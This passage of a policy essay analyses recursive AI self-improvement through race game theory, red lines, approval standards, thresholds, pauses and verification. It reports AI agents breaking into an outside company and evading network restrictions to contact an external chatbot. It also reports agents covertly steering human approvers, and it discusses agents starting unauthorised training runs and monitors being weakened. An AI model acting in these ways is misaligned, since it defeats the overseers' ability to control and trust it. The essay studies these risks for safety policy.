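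When *r* is 3/2, the excuse fails even on selfish grounds. A player whose rival has started RSI has already lost 3/2, and joining in would increase the loss to 2. Two players who understood this would abstain without an agreement, so convincing a rival who underestimates the danger would be more useful than negotiating one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the Prisoner's Dilemma to the AI industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international mechanism to slow AI development, and they acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any single laboratory from slowing down alone. This fits a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also fits a game in which each company would willingly stop if it could trust the others to stop too.

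### When a second project adds no risk

Suppose that RSI either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. One project is then as dangerous as two. Conitzer treats this as the opposite extreme, with expected damage of *r* whether one player starts or both do:

| Outcome for one player | Formula | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 1 − r | −1/2 |
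| Only the other player starts | −r | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If the other player starts, a player always gains 1 by starting too. If the other abstains, starting is worthwhile only when *r* is below 1. When *r* is above 1, both starting and both abstaining are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither player could do better by changing course alone. Both players prefer abstaining together. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other not to chase a rabbit.

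Conitzer offers another story, in which two tenants live in separate halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both enjoy candles, but if the house is flammable, a single candle will destroy all of it. (He assumes that the tenants will escape.) Each would gladly do without candles if the other did. But if one tenant has already lit some, the other can't save the house by abstaining, and might as well enjoy candles too.

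Conitzer suggests that the tenants might end up in this position by habit, even though not lighting candles is the obvious default. They used to burn tiny candles that were never hot enough to start a fire, and when the shop has only large ones left, each still expects the other to light them. AI companies may similarly expect one another to push ahead with RSI because they all pushed ahead with less dangerous systems.

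A Prisoner's Dilemma cannot arise in this version. Each player would have to do better by starting even if the other abstains, which requires *r* to be below 1, and both would have to do worse if they both start than if they both abstain, which requires *r* to be above 1.

"They will do it anyway" is a better excuse here than in the additive version, because joining a project that has already begun creates no new danger. But the excuse works only if the other player would start anyway. If each player starts only because it expects the other to, their expectations cause the disaster both wanted to avoid.

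An agreement is also easier to keep, since neither player gains by breaking it while the other complies. Each mainly needs reassurance that the other will comply. A player who thinks the other will abstain with probability *q* should abstain if *q* is greater than 1/*r*. When *r* is 3/2, the player has to be at least 67% sure that the other will abstain. When *r* is 10, anything above 10% is enough. The players therefore need less trust in each other when RSI is more dangerous.

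Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. Accidents at separate laboratories add up, while a flaw in a method that both laboratories use may not. Even separate risks add up less as they grow, because humanity can be destroyed only once. Two independent 10% risks combine to 19%, but two 60% risks combine to 84%. Extending Conitzer's game to a case where the second project adds half as much damage as the first gives these ranges:

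| Situation | Second project doubles the damage | Adds half as much | Adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain by starting | r below 1/2 | r below 2/3 | r below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Never |
| Two stable outcomes | Never | 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Abstaining is always best | r above 1 | r above 2 | Never |

In all three versions, both players would be better off if neither started, provided *r* is above 1, and neither would want to be the only one to start.

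### When being ahead is valuable in itself

Conitzer's players get the same benefit from RSI whether or not the other starts. In a real race, being the only one to have it could be worth much more. In the version where a second project adds no risk, suppose that a player who starts alone gains an extra 1 and the other loses an extra 1. With *r* at 3/2, starting alone now yields 1/2 and abstaining alone yields −5/2, while the other two outcomes are unchanged. Starting is again the better choice whatever the other player does, and the flammable house has become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

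In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and doubts that China would join a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. That condition is reasonable for a country that values its lead, but China could just as reasonably refuse an agreement that kept it behind.

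A philosophy teacher's post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that even a race for a great prize can allow cooperation. In its model, building superintelligence alone is the same kind of gamble as in the discussion of benefits and risks, so a mutual pause is stable whenever the risk of disaster is above the break-even point. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a player who knows that the rival will pause has no fear of losing, but it does affect how sure the player needs to be that the rival will pause.

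In other models, too, enough risk can turn a race into a problem of cooperation. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player expects a total payoff of 59 if both always develop AI safely and 68 if both always cut corners, before counting the chance of losing everything. Cutting corners leaves both worse off only if that chance is above about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

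The more valuable a lead in AI would be, the more dangerous it may be to race for it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would make war between great powers more likely, along with loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would let a country dominate others, since rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

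Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that when a country decides to race, its rivals can become convinced that they have to race too. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. They wrote in July 2025 that countries were not yet in a real race. Their warning about self-fulfilling predictions still applies, but it comes late for the AI companies, whose employees already describe intense competition.

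In some cases, a leader should hold back even if its rival will certainly race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their AI safe. A state that pauses can still win. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing, that the winner takes everything, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If there is also fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that the follower races and the leader pauses. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to about 62%, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, which leaves the leader better off overall. This result depends on a large lead and on the chosen numbers.

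### More players and different estimates

With more players, the Prisoner's Dilemma arises over a wider range of *r*. If *n* players all start RSI and their risks add up, each gets 1 − *nr*, so they would all be better off abstaining when *r* is above 1/*n*. But each still gains by starting as long as *r* is below 1. The dilemma therefore covers values of *r* between 1/*n* and 1, which is 1/2 to 1 with two players and 1/10 to 1 with ten.

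If additional projects add no risk, the difficulty is trust. Suppose *r* is 3/2 and each rival independently has a 90% chance of abstaining. A player with one rival can safely abstain, because 90% is above the required 67%. With nine rivals, the chance that all abstain is only 39%, so the player should start. An agreement that works for two companies may therefore fail for ten, even if each is just as trustworthy.

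Players may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks *r* is 3/2 and the other thinks it is 1/4. The optimist will start. If each project adds its own risk, the pessimist should still abstain, but if a second project adds no risk, the pessimist should start too. One optimist can thus draw in people who think RSI is a terrible idea.

When there are many developers, at least one is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose *r* is above 1, but each of ten developers has an independent 20% chance of estimating it to be below 1. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 89%. The most optimistic developer, which may simply be the one with the largest error, then decides for everyone. It would see no benefit in an agreement to abstain, so the others would have to change its mind with evidence or get a government to enforce the rules.

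### Whether a careful leader makes RSI safer

Conitzer's game treats *r* as fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with set odds. If he is right, a careful developer might reduce the danger by taking part, a premise missing from the argument that RSI is inevitable.

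However, a careful developer can increase the total risk even if its project is safer than its rival's. If the careful project has an *r* of 1/4, the rival's has an *r* of 3/4, and the risks add up, the total is 1, compared with 3/4 if the careful developer had stayed out. Taking part makes the world safer only if it reduces the rival's damage by more than 1/4, perhaps by producing safety methods that the rival adopts, or if it makes the rival less likely to start.

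Competition can also make careful developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The model gives a 50% risk of disaster with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five, assuming that taking risks can make up for any difference in ability, that every team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If the teams mind a rival's success only half as much, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

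A new team therefore raises the risk in this version of the model even if it is no more reckless than the others. The risk also rises, from 50% to 67%, if two hostile teams learn exactly how capable they both are, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. Inspections that revealed each company's progress without limiting the race could thus do harm.

The model leaves out teams that would rather lose than cut corners, and the possibility that one team's safety research helps the others. Amodei has relied on both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that Anthropic wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". But he also writes that he has recently become convinced that companies have to slow the pace at which they make models more capable.

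His change of mind suggests that one careful company's example was not enough. It does not prove that Anthropic was wrong to take part, since less careful companies might have led in its absence. Taking part can also give a company more influence over an agreement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the legislation proposed in Amodei's second essay includes a speed limit to prevent full RSI.

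A developer that joined the race only because its rivals would not stop should want an agreement for all of them to stop, and should accept one if it can check that the rivals are complying. If it refuses because it would lose its lead, then keeping that lead is part of its reason for racing.

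## Conditions, red lines and pauses

People who take the dangers of RSI seriously disagree about what to do. Some would forbid it. Others would allow it once developers had met certain conditions. A third group would now build the means to slow AI development and decide later whether to use them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for forbidding recursive self-improvement in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so precautions at individual companies would not be enough. Someone assigned to Conitzer's working group in October 2026 apparently took a similar view. He declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list of conditions for going ahead.

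People who favour conditions tend to expect companies to automate AI research in any case, and think the danger depends on which safeguards are ready by then. Those who want the means to slow down, including Anthropic, think it is too early to impose a limit, but that nobody could impose one in time without preparation. This last position has support from people who otherwise disagree about AI, including Clune, who thinks the benefits of self-improving AI outweigh its risks, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people warning about AI. Both put their names to a September 2026 paper that recommends it.

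Setting conditions can amount to a ban. The people who stayed in Conitzer's group were all sceptical of RSI and expected that several conditions would have to hold at once. Over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with many very different ones. If each of 20 conditions had an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 12%. Conitzer was dissatisfied with the less ambitious conditions, such as better cybersecurity. He would first want a coherent way of thinking about what RSI might lead to.

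### The Beijing red line

A red line is a limit, agreed in advance, that obliges developers or governments to act if it is crossed. In 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and proposed a red line for RSI, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

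This ban has an exception, whose scope depends on what "approval" and "assistance" mean. If people have to help with the work itself, the red line rules out RSI in Anthropic's strict sense, in which AI develops its successor fully autonomously, even if somebody approves it. But if supplying chips and electricity is enough, every training run in a company's data centre counts as assisted.

The red line also covers some harmless systems. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, improves itself by saving new skills without human approval. A company whose AI writes nearly all of its training code would comply as long as an engineer approved each change, though few people would consider Voyager the more dangerous of the two.

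Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to make the idea more practical after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They note that the criteria for meaningful human approval are still unclear. They don't define approval, but they recommend four safeguards that developers should have in place before AI agents reach either of two thresholds:

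| Before AI agents can | Developers should be able to |
|---|---|
| Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe |
| | Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs |
| Dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic abilities | Quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks |
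| | Stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software |

The requirement to understand the details comes closest to a standard for approval. By this standard, a signature means little unless the signer knows how the model was trained, which tests it passed and why those tests are good enough. Clymer and colleagues also say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess evidence about safety unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

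Clymer and colleagues also word the red line in two ways, as a limit on what AI systems are *able* to do and on what they are *allowed* to do. A developer that gave an agent enough access to start its own training run would break the first, stricter version even if the agent never used that access. Detecting misuse of computing power is a weaker safeguard, since it lets the developer notice an unauthorised run but doesn't make one impossible.

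### A training run proposed, coded and tested by AI

Suppose AI agents propose a training run, write the code, prepare the data and test the new model. An executive reads a ten-page summary, asks the agents some questions, and approves both the run and the use of the model. Has the developer complied?

On a lenient reading, the company has complied with the Beijing red line, because a person explicitly approved the run and the company supplied the chips. It probably has not met Clymer and colleagues' standard, which requires strong independent evidence that the agents deserved to be trusted, because all the executive's evidence came from the agents themselves.

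The executive could not be expected to read everything. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. They estimate that a person working full time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the output. A computer could check the final proof, so nobody had to read the rest, but there is no proof of safety to check for a training run.

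The executive could instead send engineers to inspect the places where a flaw would do the most harm, such as the code that rewards the model, and have them run tests that the agents had not designed or seen. If the engineers could then explain why the model was safe enough, the developer would have a good case that it complied, even though AI had done almost all the work. Whether approval is meaningful therefore depends more on where the approver gets information than on how much of the work people did.

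Outsiders would struggle to tell these two approvals apart because both carry the same signature. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. People would presumably have chosen some of those options anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and record how many of the flawed ones the approvers reject. American airports already test their staff this way by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens.

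Airport screeners see thousands of bags, but a company may approve only a few major training runs a year, which leaves few chances to test an executive with flawed proposals. Rejecting ten out of ten would still be statistically compatible with missing about a quarter of such flaws. People can also plant only the flaws they can think of, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may be more alert when they suspect a test. The method is therefore better at exposing careless approval than at proving that an executive reviews proposals carefully. If an executive accepted most of the flawed proposals, their approval would provide little assurance that a training run was sound.

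### Why exact thresholds can miss the danger

A regulator might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on what an executive understands. It could require approval and an inspection for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, which inspectors can measure. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a training run just under the limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing power. A system could also improve without a large training run, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did by rewriting the code around a fixed model. The rule would also cover a large model that only forecasts the weather.

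A ban on "dangerous self-improvement" would cover exactly the right cases, but nobody can say in advance which those are. To make the ban precise, a regulator has to choose something measurable that correlates with the danger, and that correlation can weaken as methods change and developers adapt to the rule.

It is hard to tell whether a laboratory has crossed the lower threshold that Clymer and colleagues define. A laboratory crosses it when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, so losing it would cut their output by 75%. Laying off half of them would cut it by 50% if output is proportional to staff, which would put Anthropic over the threshold. Under METR's assessment, Anthropic would be below it. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress,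 losing it would slow progress by 40%, less than the 50% from layoffs. But the answer also depends on the actual effect of the layoffs, which no company will carry out as a test. If the remaining staff got in one another's way less, progress might slow by only 30%, and Anthropic would be over the threshold again.

AI agents cross the higher threshold if they could rapidly (within a year, for example) reach abilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They must also need "little compute", which Clymer and colleagues define as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. This limit is oddly high for "little", and if they meant a hundredth, it would be 10,000 times lower. Nobody could confirm directly that agents had crossed this threshold without letting them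 acquire the catastrophic abilities.

Clymer and colleagues say their thresholds are tools for communication, not triggers for action. That is sensible given these difficulties, but it means the thresholds are not red lines.

An exact threshold can also be confirmed too late. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework included in its highest threshold for self-improvement making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If it took four months to confirm that the threshold had been met, the company would already have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

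Another problem is that an average doesn't show how AI's work is distributed across projects. Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of its research could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. The second would be more worrying, because people would be supervising a nearly closed loop in those projects. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

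Another proposed measure is how quickly people respond when monitors flag suspicious behaviour. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. A government could treat a growing delay as a reason to intervene. The delay measures the loss of oversight more directly than the amount of AI-written code, but a company could shorten it by making its monitors less sensitive.

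Exact thresholds are still useful if people don't rely on them alone. Many countries set an exact limit on drivers' blood alcohol but can also prosecute a sober driver for dangerous driving. An AI law could similarly use a measurable threshold to trigger an independent inspection, and let the inspectors judge the danger and act on it. A badly chosen threshold would then cause an unnecessary or late inspection instead of an unnecessary or late ban. Much would depend on whether the inspectors were competent and independent.

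### Proposals for slowing down

In its June 2026 essay on RSI, Anthropic argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI so that society and alignment research could catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argues that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

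Anthropic gives up little by making such a promise as long as nobody can verify a pause. The company says it will help build the systems needed for verification, and its spending on them will be a better guide to its intentions than the promise.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask for a slowdown.

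The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the reasoning behind the letter. It found evidence that companies were getting closer to automating AI research. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and the companies' leaders expect full automation by 2028. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI's abilities. The claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative arguments. IFP still thinks the possible harm is serious enough to justify preparing.

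IFP proposes defining "pacing" as an if-then rule. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, to defences such as better cybersecurity, or to spreading existing AI. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

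IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to prepare for this:

| Aim | Number | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Public data on automated research, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for rapid gains in ability |
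| Verification | 6 | Test sites, prizes, a fully verifiable data centre, ways to monitor other countries' AI computing |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
| The American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, protection of models from theft, more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China, shared work among national AI institutes |

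None of these recommendations would itself limit self-improvement. The largest group, seven in all, would help the United States stay ahead, which IFP thinks would give the country more time and leverage. But these seven could make the two recommendations on cooperation harder to carry out, because China has little reason to trust a partner that is trying to deny it chips.

The September paper is by Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They explain why governments would have to prepare in advance. If returns to research stayed at the levels estimated from past AI progress and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues consider such an "intelligence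 explosion" far from certain, as Olson (2026) points out in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider four ways of constraining automated research:

- requirements that developers must meet before they continue, which could include a limit on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period;
- tools for checking whether companies and countries are keeping to an agreement;
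- closer oversight of data centres, with ways to pause particular kinds of work;
- isolated computer networks for some tests and uses of AI that does AI research.

A limit on the growth of abilities is the most direct of these ideas, but it would be difficult to apply. If a regulator allowed a gain of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would have to rely on forecasts or restrict the use of finished models, because a company can't measure a model's score until it has trained the model. A model could also become much better at one dangerous skill without gaining many points overall. Pausing particular work in a data centre is more targeted. It could let a company stop its automated research and keep serving customers, but the operator would need a reliable way to tell research work from customer requests.

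### What companies and governments have done

Several leading developers list automated AI research as a risk in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company has announced it may soon meet, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They add that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Semafor reported that when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Crossing the threshold may therefore require less of the company than outsiders would assume.

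Companies have paused training after security failures, rather than because a model reached a threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Stan reports that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models.

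These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work, at least briefly, without waiting for its rivals. They are weak evidence that a company would stop RSI, because each was a response to an immediate security problem that the company could hope to fix. They also did not reduce automation in the end. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every day of human work in September, and 5.7 by November.

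On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord does not limit RSI, though auditors could make a future limit easier to enforce.

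Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was dropped from its assessment partway through. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard requiring companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure those people use their own judgement, and every case in which an AI made such a decision anyway. Outsiders could then check something close to the Beijing red line.

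Two bills in Congress would go further by giving a cabinet secretary emergency powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A secretary could act much faster than Congress, but only after learning that something was wrong.

### Could anyone verify a pause?

Anthropic says compliance is much harder to verify for AI than for other technologies that countries have agreed to limit. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they run on have many other uses. The United States and the Soviet Union verified the removal of a class of missiles under a treaty signed in 1987, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

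Limits on RSI are especially hard to verify because RSI can advance on chips that a company already has. Inspectors who find a large data centre must still determine whether the company is using it to serve customers or to design the next model. Many of IFP's recommendations therefore concern verification technology.

A temporary pause doesn't need perfect verification. Suppose inspectors could reliably monitor large data centres but missed a secret one with a hundredth of the computing power of a leading laboratory. If the secret centre's algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would need a little over four years to match what the leading laboratory could do when the pause began. A small secret project would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the whole industry does now, which would lengthen the delay, though automated researchers could shorten it. Inspections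 that catch only large projects might therefore make a two-year pause worthwhile but would be much less useful for a permanent ban.

### Surveillance and the abuse of power

The same calculation shows why a long pause could require increasing surveillance. Inspectors might begin with a few dozen enormous data centres, which would barely affect most people's privacy. As algorithms improved, dangerous research would need fewer chips, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers or accept missing some of it.

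A government could also use inspections to learn companies' secrets, or enforce a pause against its critics and exempt its friends. Chan and colleagues warn of such abuse, and IFP recommends against creating any regulatory body likely to be misused. Narrow powers that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce the danger, as would inspectors from more than one country. These precautions work best for a short pause that covers only the largest data centres. The case for permanent control of everyone's computers is much weaker, even if one believes RSI would be very dangerous.

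### Limits that come too early

If AI progress never accelerates much, a limit on automated research will have delayed useful work for nothing. Epoch AI's data show no recent speedup, which is a good reason to take this objection seriously. A limit could also lock in today's ideas about which methods are dangerous.

An if-then rule partly answers this objection, because it restricts nothing until a company crosses the threshold. Preparation also costs less than a pause, and much of it, such as better cybersecurity and protection against model theft, would be useful even if RSI stalls.

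Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most of the safety practices they discussed would take more than two years to prepare. If the companies are right to expect full automation by 2028, a government that began preparing only then would be at least two years late. IFP adds that politicians who are unprepared when something goes wrong may adopt crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow dangerous research but also deprive people of chips they need for other purposes.

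### Lost benefits

A pause could also delay medical treatments and other benefits of AI. IFP replies that companies could use the same chips and staff to spread existing AI more widely or to develop applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Patients might then gain more in the next few years than if companies used their best models mainly to build better ones.

This reply is much stronger for a pause of a year or two than for a longer one. Existing AI has useful work left to do, but a cure that needs a more capable system would still have to wait. Companies may also refuse to move their chips to work that earns less, unless a government pays or requires them to.
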